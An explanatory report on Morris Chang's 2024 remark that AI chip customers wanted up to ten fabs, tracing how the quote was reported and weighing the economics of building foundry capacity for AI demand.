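# Morris Chang on AI chip demand and how many fabs it will need

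## What Morris Chang said about AI and chip factories in 2024

On 24 February 2024, Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), devoted part of his speech at the opening of the company's first factory in Japan to artificial intelligence. He said that people who wanted AI chips were now talking about whole factories rather than quantities of chips, and as many as ten factories, a figure he could hardly believe. He expected real demand to fall between an ordinary large order and the numbers he had been hearing. TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia sells for AI, so the number of factories it builds helps determine how much AI hardware anyone can buy.

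Chang started TSMC in 1987, having earlier run integrated circuits at Texas Instruments. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, for instance, designs processors but owns no chip factories. When Chang lectured at MIT, MIT (2023) wrote that TSMC had reshaped the industry by concentrating on manufacturing and leaving design to other companies.

Chang was 92 when he gave the speech and had retired from TSMC in June 2018. Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor sector to grow faster than global GDP* (2018), published that month, called him the former chairman. In *Morris Chang*, a DIGITIMES Asia report on the ceremony, Lin listed Mark Liu as TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei as its chief executive and Chang simply as its founder. His remark was therefore a guess by a retired man who knew the business extremely well but no longer had to approve new factories, rather than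 company guidance.

### Wafers, fabs and nodes

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 mm (12 inches) across in modern plants. Machines build the circuits of many chips on a wafer at once, in layers, and a saw or laser then cuts the chips apart. One wafer can hold hundreds of small chips, but only several dozen of the largest AI processors.

The factory that does this is called a fab. Its capacity is usually given in wafers per month, the number of new wafers it can start processing in a month. Fabs differ widely in size, so the capacity of "ten fabs" depends on how big they are. TSMC calls its largest plants gigafabs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs to build* puts a gigafab at around 100,000 wafers a month, and the price of a large, fully equipped one for the newest chips at well over $20 billion. Ten would cost well over $200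 billion. TSMC planned to spend between $28 billion and $32 billion on all its plant and equipment in 2024, so ten gigafabs would have used its entire budget for about seven years at that rate.

Fabs also differ in what they can make. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, and a lower number means a newer generation with smaller, denser circuitry. The number was once a measurement of something on the chip, but today it is closer to a model name. A fab equipped for 28 nm cannot make 3 nm chips.

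The plant Chang was opening shows both differences. It stands in Kumamoto Prefecture, on the island of Kyushu, and belongs to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a joint venture in which TSMC holds 86.5%. Sony's chip subsidiary, the car-parts maker Denso and Toyota hold the rest. Kumamoto Prefecture's *シリコンアイランド九州の復活に向けて* ("Towards the revival of Silicon Island Kyushu"), a 2023 briefing, gives a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month for an investment of about $8.6 billion. That capacity is roughly half a gigafab's. Lim (2024) writes in *Japan lost its early lead in chips to companies in Korea* that the plant would make chips in the 12 to 28 nm range, which would be the most advanced made in Japan but were several generations behind TSMC's best. Such chips suit cars, industrial equipment and Sony's image sensors. Nvidia's main AI processor at the time, the H100, needed a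 4 nm-class process.

Chang's remark about AI was therefore about the industry and had little to do with the building behind him. The second Kumamoto fab, however, which TSMC had just announced with a 6/7 nm process, would serve demand for AI chips as well as self-driving cars, the Taipei Times reported at the time. Two years later, TSMC changed the plan in favour of more powerful AI chips, according to Caixin's *TSMC to Make Advanced AI Chips at New Japanese Plant* (2026). Even so, Lin puts the planned capacity of both fabs together at a little over 100,000 wafers a month. The entire site, at an investment of more than $20 billion, would have about the capacity of one of the ten gigafabs in the largest request.

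### The wording

Most of the speech was about Japan. Chang recalled visiting in 1968 to discuss a joint venture with Akio Morita, the co-founder of Sony. Morita told him that the yield in Japan, the share of working chips on each wafer, would pleasantly surprise him, and it did. Chang said he was now waiting to see whether the yield at the Kumamoto plant would surprise him too, though TSMC's good yields in Taiwan made that harder. He hoped the plant would start "a renaissance of semiconductor manufacturing in Japan".

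Reporters focused on Chang's prediction of a chip renaissance in Japan. Nikkei Asia, whose article is the source of nearly every English version of the AI remark, led with it, as the reprint in Caixin's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang Predicts Japan 'Chip Renaissance'* (2024) shows. Lim, writing about the speech in Fortune a week later, did not mention AI.

No full transcript or recording of the speech seems to be public. The longest quotation in circulation is one Tom's Hardware took from Nikkei. "They are not talking about tens of thousands of wafers," Chang said. He said they were talking about fabs, and described their request as "We need three fabs, five fabs, 10 fabs." He added, "Well, I can hardly believe that one."

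The figures of three, five and ten fabs come from Chang's imitation of a conversation, not from an actual order, and they climb as numbers do when someone tells a good story. "That one" is singular and directly follows "10 fabs", so the natural reading is that Chang balked at ten, and he did not say that three or five was absurd.

The forecast is less well sourced than the quotation. Tom's Hardware puts "between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs" in quotation marks but introduces it with "The report says Chang predicts", so the wording may be Nikkei's rather than Chang's. The Taipei Times, which covered the ceremony from Kumamoto, gives a different upper end in its summary, which has AI demand being enormous and "requiring tens of thousands wafers and 10 fabs".

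That makes no sense as a quantity, since nobody who needs ten fabs would bother to add a few tens of thousands of wafers. The word "between" has evidently dropped out, so the sentence no longer shows that Chang was giving a range. But "10" fits the quotation, which stops at ten, better than "tens of fabs" does, and it comes from a newspaper that had someone in the room. Chang may well have said "ten fabs", and Nikkei's reporter may have heard "tens". We can't settle this without a recording.

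### Who "they" were

In the quoted remarks, Chang says only "they", and the more specific descriptions come from the people who reported them. Tom's Hardware says customers approached Chang. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Customers Request Construction of Additional AI Chip Fabs* (2024) describes them as unnamed customers of TSMC. Maruccia, in *TSMC founder foresees the need for up to 10 new fabs*, says Chang spoke with representatives of AI chip companies. The agreement among these reports counts for very little, because Tom's Hardware and TechPowerUp both credit Nikkei, TechPowerUp also credits Tom's Hardware, and Maruccia quotes the same sentences without adding any new ones.

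There is some reason to doubt the word "customers". A company that wanted TSMC to build it a factory would ask Wei, who could approve it, rather than a founder who had retired six years earlier. Chang could have been repeating what TSMC's managers had told him, or what he had heard from people in the industry. Customers did attend the ceremony, according to the company statement in insideHPC's *TSMC Opens JASM Chip Fab Subsidiary in Japan* (2024), but the statement does not identify them.

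Tom's Hardware and TechPowerUp mentioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who according to press reports that month wanted to raise as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a network of chip plants. The timing fits, and ten fabs sounds modest beside that plan. But neither outlet had evidence that Chang meant Altman, and Tom's Hardware said only that "perhaps" he did.

How much weight the request deserves depends on who "they" were. Nvidia places orders with TSMC and pays for them, so a foundry can build in response to its requests with some confidence. In early 2024, OpenAI had no chip of its own in production and got its computing power through other companies, so a request from OpenAI would have been a statement of what it hoped to use some day. A foundry has to be more skeptical of that kind of request, and Chang's remark "I can hardly believe that one" expresses such skepticism.

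### From "hardly believe" to "foresees"

The remark changed as other outlets reported it. Tom's Hardware's headline, which refers to unnamed customers who want ten fabs, is fairly close to Nikkei's quotation apart from the word "customers". Maruccia's headline for the website TechSpot departs much further from the quotation by presenting Chang himself as foreseeing the need for up to ten. In the article, Maruccia attributes to Chang the claim that at this rate TSMC "will need to open three, five, ten new fabs", but omits the sentence in which Chang doubts the number. Maruccia then reports Chang's forecast of a middle figure, but presents it as Chang tempering his own "bombastic predictions", when he had been tempering someone else's.

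Chang, TSMC's retired founder, was expressing scepticism about the largest number he had heard, but by 4 March the remark was being attributed to the company. SemiMedia's *TSMC* (2024) ran under a headline in which TSMC announces that "Customers want us to build ten fabs", and it said the remark came from an interview rather than a ceremony. Readers of this version would have thought TSMC was reporting its orders.

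### How wide the range is

Read literally, Chang's forecast covers a wide range. If "tens of thousands of wafers" means 30,000 a month and the upper end is ten gigafabs, or 1,000,000 wafers a month, the top of the range is about 33 times the bottom.

He expected the answer to lie in between, but for a range like this "in between" could mean almost anything. The ordinary average of the two ends is 515,000 wafers a month, or about five gigafabs. The geometric midpoint is the figure that exceeds the low end by the same factor as the high end exceeds it. To find it, multiply the two ends and take the square root:

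√(30,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ 173,000 wafers a month

That is fewer than two gigafabs. The geometric midpoint is usually a better summary of a guess that spans more than a factor of ten, because the ordinary average depends almost entirely on the top end. But nothing suggests that Chang had either calculation in mind.

Reading the low end as a monthly rate is also an assumption. Chang spoke of wafers, not of wafers per month, and a customer can order 30,000 wafers once, for delivery over a year. That works out at only 2,500 a month. The upper end is just as loose, since "tens of fabs" means at least twenty if one takes it literally, and the fabs need not be gigafabs. The range and its midpoint move as follows:

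| Reading | Low end (wafers a month) | High end (wafers a month) | High end ÷ low end | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 a month to ten gigafabs | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 33 | 173,000 |
| 30,000 a month to twenty gigafabs | 30,000 | 2,000,000 | 67 | 245,000 |
| 30,000 a month to ten fabs the size of the first Kumamoto plant | 30,000 | 550,000 | 18 | 128,000 |
| 30,000 a year to ten gigafabs | 2,500 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 50,000 |

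The midpoints run from half a gigafab to about two and a half. That range is narrower than one might expect from such a vague statement, and it suggests that roughly one or two new gigafabs for AI is a fair reading of what Chang said. The ordinary average is higher, at five or more, if the fabs are gigafabs.

The published accounts also don't give a date for the demand, and five gigafabs by 2027 is a very different forecast from five by 2040. They cover only processors. AI systems also need memory chips, which other companies make in other fabs, and Chang's range does not seem to include those.

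### Chang's later remarks

Chang appears to have said nothing more in public, up to December 2026, about how many AI chips or fabs the world will need. In *Morris Chang on Pat Gelsinger, Jensen Huang and Samsung* (2025), a DIGITIMES Asia video, he mentioned AI while discussing Intel. He said its former chief executive Pat Gelsinger had concentrated on the foundry business and, with hindsight, should perhaps have concentrated on AI. Later that year, in a video marking the start of production of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at TSMC's Arizona plant, he spoke of his old dream of building fabs in the United States.

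In early 2026, Chang, aged 94 and using a wheelchair, had dinner in Taipei with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. It was Chang's first public appearance in more than a year, according to Nenni's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang Makes First Public Appearance In A Year*. Huang, rather than Chang, spoke to reporters, saying that Chang's mind was as sharp as ever and that TSMC would have to expand its capacity substantially over the next decade.

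## The case for building many more fabs

Huang's call for expansion is part of a wider argument that chipmakers should build capacity years before they have orders for it. The argument assumes that more computing power makes AI more capable and useful, and that people use more AI as it gets better and cheaper. It also assumes that fabs take so long to build that waiting for orders guarantees a shortage, and that a shortage costs more than idle plants.

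### More computing power makes AI more useful

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave figures for this in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year. He wrote that every tenfold increase in investment so far seemed to have paid for itself. He estimated that the chip cluster that trained GPT-4 cost about $500 million, and by then Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly earning billions a year from AI.

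Critics doubted that the money was going to the right method. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime AI critic, asked why Altman thought large language models were the only path, as Daniel (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*. Language models have become far more capable since then, so this objection is now much weaker. A more awkward objection is that Aschenbrenner himself thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would likely be enough for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at intellectual work in general. If so, training alone does not justify dozens of new fabs, and most of the demand has to come from people using the models.

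### People use more AI as it gets better and cheaper

Altman compares AI to electricity, saying that people find more and better uses for it as it becomes easier to get. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an analysis from early 2026, quotes executives of four hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The executives, from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, all describe more demand than they can serve. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had repeatedly built to what it considered an aggressive assumption and then wanted more. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, now makes Altman's argument too. In October 2026 he told analysts that open AI models would make AI cheaper to adopt and so raise demand for advanced chips, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the call.

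But cheaper AI also means fewer chips per task. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta as expecting to make Muse, its personal AI agent, over ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that gain came entirely from software, use of Muse would have to grow more than tenfold before Meta needed more chips to run it. The shortages suggest that use has grown faster than efficiency so far, but we can only guess whether it still will in the 2030s, when fabs started today have to recover their costs.

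### Waiting for orders guarantees a shortage

Wei said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC's budget for the year, then $52 billion to $56 billion, would therefore add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Stratechery blames the current shortage on the same delay. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the hyperscalers' spending rose sharply, but TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024.

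For a while, TSMC could meet growing AI demand without new fabs by shifting capacity from other customers. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips took less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024, which left room for AI to grow several times over. Much less room remains now. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and forecasts 86% in 2027, which would leave little for phones and ordinary processors.

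A different objection is that fabs may not be the bottleneck. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the main constraint. Cloud companies told Wei in January 2026 that the main constraint was TSMC's silicon. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects it to be ASML by 2030. ASML is the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits, and a fab can't print those circuits without them. If Patel is right, building ahead of demand has to start with ASML's suppliers.

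### A shortage costs more than idle plants

*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, has the best numbers for this premise. TSMC had spent about $150 billion on plant and equipment in five years, which is $30 billion a year when spread over five years of use. Nvidia used roughly a fifth of TSMC's capacity, or $6 billion worth, and made about $200 billion in revenue and $100 billion in earnings from it.

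These figures give a rough test for when to build. Call the yearly profit from the chips E, the yearly cost of the plant C, and the probability that anyone wants the chips p. Building is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × E > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + E) = 6 ÷ 106 ≈ 6%

On these numbers, an extra fab is a good bet even if it has a 94% chance of standing idle. That figure is too optimistic, because Nvidia earned those profits during a shortage and more fabs would push chip prices down. The profits also depend on Nvidia's designs and on scarce memory, which a new fab does not supply. If an extra fab brought in a tenth as much, the threshold would be about 38%. Building would still be a good bet, but only for someone who thinks the demand is fairly likely to appear.

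The bigger problem is that E and C belong to different companies. TSMC pays for an idle fab, while Nvidia and the hyperscalers collect most of the gain from a busy one. Stratechery considers TSMC's caution rational for this reason, but argues that this caution passes the risk to the hyperscalers, who could miss out on hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. It proposes making Samsung or Intel a serious rival, so that TSMC could lose business by waiting. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that Nvidia could subsidise a whole new generation of fabs, but doubts that it would.

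Even Huang said in July 2026 that the constraints on chips, land, power and workers were good, because they postpone the day when supply overtakes demand (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies the chip boom will go bust soon*). Nvidia has obvious reasons to take this view, since it sells scarce chips at high margins.

### Altman's 36 fabs

Altman took the argument further than anyone. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Intel, TSMC and Samsung were potential partners in his proposed network of chip plants. In February, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources for a figure of up to $7 trillion for the project, which Daniel calculated was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Altman told his critics on X that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail.

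In September 2024, The New York Times reported that Altman had told executives at TSMC's headquarters that building 36 chip plants and additional data centres would take $7 trillion and many years. The executives reportedly found this so absurd that they started calling him a "podcasting bro".

The nickname became famous on thin evidence. The newspaper spoke to nine people about OpenAI's negotiations, all anonymous, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as 'podcasting bro'*. Only two of them, "briefed on the conversation", described the meeting, and they may not have been in the room. Only one of those two mentioned the nickname. Wei's remark at TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June 2024 that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe" is better evidence, because he made it in public. Chang had said something very similar about ten fabs. Altman does not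 seem to have replied to the TSMC story, and his post on X came seven months before it.

The fabs account for only a small part of the $7 trillion. At about $20 billion each, 36 gigafabs would cost $720 billion, about a tenth of the total. TechSpot cites a higher price from the New York Times report, $43 billion for each factory that Altman wanted the United Arab Emirates to fund. At that price, 36 would cost about $1.5 trillion, still less than a quarter of the total. Hutcheson, a chip industry analyst, calculates in *Sam Altman's $7T play to save the semiconductor industry* that the whole sum would have bought around 300 gigafabs.

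So at least $5 trillion was for something else. Nobody has published a breakdown, but the New York Times account mentions data centres, and Altman's team also discussed electricity. TechSpot reports that in Tokyo they proposed reusing decommissioned nuclear plants. Data centres could easily use that much money. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* equates $2 trillion of spending in 2030 with about 66 gigawatts of AI data centres, or $30 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, $6 trillion buys about 200 gigawatts, which would use more than 40% of the electricity the United States now generates. Chips make up 60% to 70% of a data centre's cost, so much of the $7 trillion may have been for buying the chips that the 36 fabs would make.

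The plan's output was arguably harder to believe than its cost. Thirty-six gigafabs could start 3.6 million wafers a month, nine times Aschenbrenner's estimate of TSMC's entire advanced capacity in 2024. OpenAI later talked of hundreds of billions of dollars instead of trillions.

### Aschenbrenner's dozens of gigafabs

Aschenbrenner thought people were wrong to mock the $7 trillion figure. He expected worldwide AI investment to double every year or so, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030, when a single training cluster might cost over $1 trillion. He wrote that TSMC would need dozens of new gigafabs to make hundreds of millions of AI processors a year, and he feared it would not even try to build them. With memory, packaging and networking, the cost could exceed $1 trillion.

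His own figures support fewer fabs than "dozens". He put TSMC's advanced capacity at 400,000 wafers a month and AI's needs in 2030 at four times that. This comes to 1.6 million wafers a month, or 16 gigafabs, at a cost of $320 billion. "Dozens" would mean at least half as many again. At about 35 H100-class processors per wafer, the 16 fabs would make some 670 million processors a year, which fits his forecast of "many 100s of millions".

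Aschenbrenner's spending forecast has done better. Four hyperscalers alone will spend more in 2026 than he forecast for the whole world, although some of that spending is not on AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his essay, also rates his forecasts on computing and energy above his political ones.

### Stargate and OpenAI's later deals

OpenAI shifted its plans from chip plants to data centres. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data-centre programme with a headline figure of $500 billion, and later that year Altman spoke of building a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At $30 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $1.6 trillion a year.

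Part of Stargate physically exists. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction that should have computing power equal to about 5.1 million H100s by late 2028. Oracle, not OpenAI, owns the chips there.

The largest deal is in Ohio. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), OpenAI has secured up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Pike County, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028, and Nvidia will back the first phase with as much as $105 billion. Lilly's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (2026) puts that phase at 4.25 gigawatts. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* gives higher figures, 10 gigawatts for the site and 5 for the first phase, perhaps because they include power for cooling and other equipment. The lease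 is a real commitment, but about 90% of the computing capacity isn't planned until 2028 at the earliest.

Announced investments in this business can also shrink. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

### Huang's doubling

In February 2026 Huang said that TSMC would have to double its capacity over the next decade, and that Nvidia's demand alone would require an expansion of more than 100%, TechNode reported. Doubling in ten years takes growth of only about 7% a year. Aschenbrenner estimated, using revenue as a proxy, that TSMC had roughly doubled in the previous five years.

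By July Huang was saying that the chip industry must become five to ten times larger within a decade, which means growing 17% to 26% a year. The two statements, neither of which came with any money for fabs, may be compatible, because an industry can grow in revenue by charging more for each wafer.

### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk wants to build the fabs himself. Terafab, a project of Tesla and SpaceX, is supposed to make one million wafers a month, according to KrASIA. That equals the output of ten gigafabs, the number Chang could hardly believe. When a shareholder asked about Terafab in June 2026, Wei wished Musk "good luck" and said it would take a long time.

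Tesla and SpaceX plan to spend far less than the $200 billion or more that ten gigafabs would cost. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) describes a first investment in Grimes County, and that $16.8 billion would not pay for one gigafab. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a long-term figure of $119 billion, enough for about six, with test chips in 2027. Construction began in April 2026 at Tesla's Austin campus, but the companies plan to put production in Grimes County, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*.

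Musk has also turned to TSMC for help with Terafab, whose output would go only to Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. He confirmed the talks in early October, when Intel was the only other named partner (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). TSMC first acknowledged them in mid-October (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). Wei said several arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the plant. Musk may now accept that, according to a DIGITIMES report relayed by Seyfferth (2026) in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* ("Musk could let TSMC run Terafab after all").

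If Musk paid for the plant and TSMC ran it, the cost of idle capacity would fall on the customer who asked for it. Altman's proposal, at least as the New York Times described it, did not put that cost on the customer.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the full-year total at as much as $828 billion by adding SpaceX and using the top of each company's range. Fitzgerald and Quiroz-Gutierrez both expect or cite forecasts of about $1 trillion in 2027.

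The same four companies and Oracle have committed to over $3 trillion of future spending, according to the Chinese financial website 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. The companies count these commitments differently, and some of the money is for things like content licences and consumer hardware.

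| Plan | Spent by late 2026 | Committed | Only talked of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 36 fabs | Nothing known | Nothing known | $5 trillion to $7 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner's gigafabs | None (a forecast) | None | Over $1 trillion |
| OpenAI's data centres | Total not public; sites under construction | Ohio lease, with up to $105 billion of Nvidia backing | A gigawatt a week |
| Huang's doubling of TSMC | None (a forecast) | None | No sum given |
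| Terafab | Total not public; work under way in Austin | $16.8 billion planned as a first investment | $119 billion |
| Hyperscalers | Over $515 billion in nine months (four companies) | Over $3 trillion (with Oracle) | About $1 trillion in 2027 |

Almost all the money spent so far has gone on data centres and the chips inside them, and very little on customers' own fabs. Alphabet's filings come closest to showing the commitment a foundry would want, with $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, including multiyear agreements to secure capacity for technical infrastructure. Some of that should reach TSMC as orders, and TSMC can build much more easily for a customer that has signed for its chips years ahead than for one that asks for ten fabs. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, so their ability to keep signing such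 agreements depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

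## The case for adding capacity cautiously

A foundry pays for a fab years before customers pay for the chips, and it still bears the cost if they change their minds. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, including two to three for construction. TSMC therefore has to guess in 2026 how many chips people will want in 2029, and a fab has little use besides making chips.

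Building new capacity also puts more money at risk than it used to. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that each unit of capacity costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei expected to pay for four or more plants, an average of up to $25 billion each. Some of them will do advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one closely connected unit. Packaging takes less capital, so the chip fabs probably cost more than the average.

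### What a half-empty fab costs

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years of its use. TSMC writes off its machines, which make up most of a fab's cost, over about five years. A $20 billion fab therefore adds roughly $4 billion a year to TSMC's costs, whether or not the fab is used. The actual amount is a little lower because buildings last longer than machines.

Suppose the fab is a gigafab that can start 1.2 million wafers a year. In 2025, TSMC spent about a third of its revenue on capital expenditure, so as a rough estimate, $20 billion of plant should bring in about $60 billion over five years, or $12 billion a year. TSMC's operating margin was 51%, which puts the fab's total costs at about $6 billion a year, made up of $4 billion of depreciation and $2 billion of other costs. Assume, generously, that the other costs halve when output halves.

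| | Full use | Half use | Half use, prices 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Revenue | $12 billion | $6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Depreciation | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Other costs | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Operating profit | $6 billion | $1 billion | −$0.2 billion |

At full prices, a fab running at half capacity earns only a sixth of the profit it would earn at full capacity, and it breaks even at 40%. But prices tend to fall in a glut, because TSMC has already spent the $20 billion and is better off accepting any order that covers the running costs of about $1,700 a wafer than leaving the capacity idle, and rivals with empty fabs will reason the same way.

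For TSMC and Nvidia together, an extra fab looked worth building with as little as a 6% chance that demand would fill it. TSMC alone needs a much higher chance. A full fab earns it $6 billion a year and an idle one loses it $4 billion, so it needs a 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40% chance to break even on average. It aims for more than breaking even, with a target return on equity in the high twenties of percent.

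TSMC also clearly does better with too few fabs than with too many, though it has said it won't price opportunistically. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and Wendell Huang gave high utilisation as one of the reasons.

### Why customers' forecasts run high

TSMC can't determine how much capacity to add by asking its customers what they need. Wei said in July that he believed each of them was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each plan to win half the market, their sincere forecasts add up to 150% of it.

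Shortages make this worse, because a customer who expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order double, or to place the same order with two suppliers. The analyst Jay Goldberg raised this problem in a podcast debate in September 2026, which 鲍 describes in *AI瓶颈大辩论* ("The great AI bottleneck debate"). He said these phantom orders vanish as soon as supply loosens, which is when the new fabs open.

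The chip shortage during the pandemic was followed by a surplus. In 2021, when carmakers and electronics companies were desperate for chips, TSMC planned to spend $100 billion over three years. Sales of PCs and graphics cards then fell, leaving customers with too many chips. In one quarter of 2022, Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had promised to buy. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in 2023.

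Nobody can say how much of the earlier demand came from padded orders, because people also bought fewer PCs. The spending wasn't wasted, because Nvidia's H100 used a version of the 5 nm process that TSMC had been expanding during the boom, and AI used some of the spare capacity. If there were a glut of AI fabs in 2028, it would take another large new use for chips to fill them in the same way.

### Chang's own record

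Chang had to make this kind of decision himself in 2009. TSMC's board made him chief executive again, at 77, from 12 June (TSMC, 2009). He had remained chairman after stepping down as chief executive. In Acquired's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), he said he took the job back because his successor had laid off 600 or 700 people, and because TSMC was having trouble with its 40 nm process and was in a dispute with Nvidia over it.

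In April 2009, during the financial crisis, TSMC cut its planned capital expenditure for the year to $1.5 billion. Within a week of returning, Chang restored it to about $1.9 billion, roughly the 2008 level, according to *TSMC revives its strategy for investment* (VPM Campus Photo, 2009). The research firm Gartner expected spending across the chip industry to fall by nearly 45% that year.

Chang then raised spending much further. TSMC spent $2.67 billion in 2009, although its revenue had fallen from $10.6 billion to $9 billion, and he planned to spend $4.8 billion in 2010, more than three times the budget he had inherited. Competitors soon increased their spending too. Liu (2010) reported in *Taiwan's Chipmakers Embrace Bold Expansion Plans Amid Robust Market Recovery* that by May 2010 United Microelectronics, another Taiwanese foundry, was nearly doubling its own.

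Chang explained his reasoning on a call with analysts in January 2010 (TSMC, 2010). He put 94% of the money into advanced nodes, mainly 40/45 nm and 28 nm. Nvidia was perhaps the largest customer for 40 nm, and more than two dozen companies were already working with TSMC on 28 nm. TSMC expected its fabs to run at or near full capacity, and Chang called the unmet demand for advanced nodes "a huge number". He was also tracking his major customers' inventories, which were below normal for the season.

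Chang saw almost no risk of overcapacity in the newest processes over the next two years, because TSMC was far ahead of other foundries. He saw a slight risk in older processes but preferred it to losing market share and customers' confidence. When an analyst asked about 2011, he said it was much too early to discuss that year's spending.

The investment paid off, and the market grew much faster than Chang had predicted. Semiconductor Digest (2009) reported that he expected the foundry business to grow by at most half, to $14–15 billion, by 2018. TSMC's revenue in 2018 was about $34 billion. This suggests that he could badly underestimate a boom while investing heavily in it. Smartphones account for much of the difference, so the investment's success doesn't prove that his judgement was perfect.

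Chang's largest bet came later, when Apple wanted chips made at 20 nm, a process TSMC had not planned to offer. He committed $9 billion, nearly half of TSMC's cash reserves, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. "I bet the company, but I didn't think I would lose," he said. Apple became one of TSMC's largest customers.

This record supports boldness more than caution, but Chang expanded boldly for customers he could name and products they were already designing. He also stayed within what TSMC could afford. His 2010 spending plan equalled about 53% of the previous year's revenue. Ten gigafabs would have cost $200 billion, nearly three times TSMC's 2023 revenue, so his disbelief in 2024 was consistent with how he had run the company.

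### TSMC's spending since 2021

From 2023, even as its spending fell, TSMC was making forecasts of its revenue from AI chips, and it kept having to raise them.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue | TSMC's forecast of AI chip revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30 billion | 53% | No separate forecast |
| 2022 | $36 billion | 48% | No separate forecast |
| 2023 | $30 billion | 44% | Close to 50% a year for five years |
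| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% | 50% a year for five years |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 34% | Mid-forties of percent a year, 2024 to 2029 |
| 2026 | $60 billion to $64 billion (budget) | About 35% | Mid-to-high fifties of percent a year, 2024 to 2029 |

The lower growth rate in the 2025 forecast is not a downgrade, because it starts from a higher base after AI revenue roughly tripled in 2024. Over five years, annual growth in the mid-forties percent multiplies revenue by more than six, while growth in the mid-to-high fifties multiplies it by nine or ten.

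The first forecast was the least accurate. In July 2023 TSMC said AI processors made up about 6% of its revenue and would reach the low teens within five years. By 2025 AI accelerators, a category TSMC defines slightly differently, had reached the high teens. In July 2026 an analyst asked for an updated growth rate. Wei declined to give a number because it kept rising, and said only that it was "stronger than what we said before".

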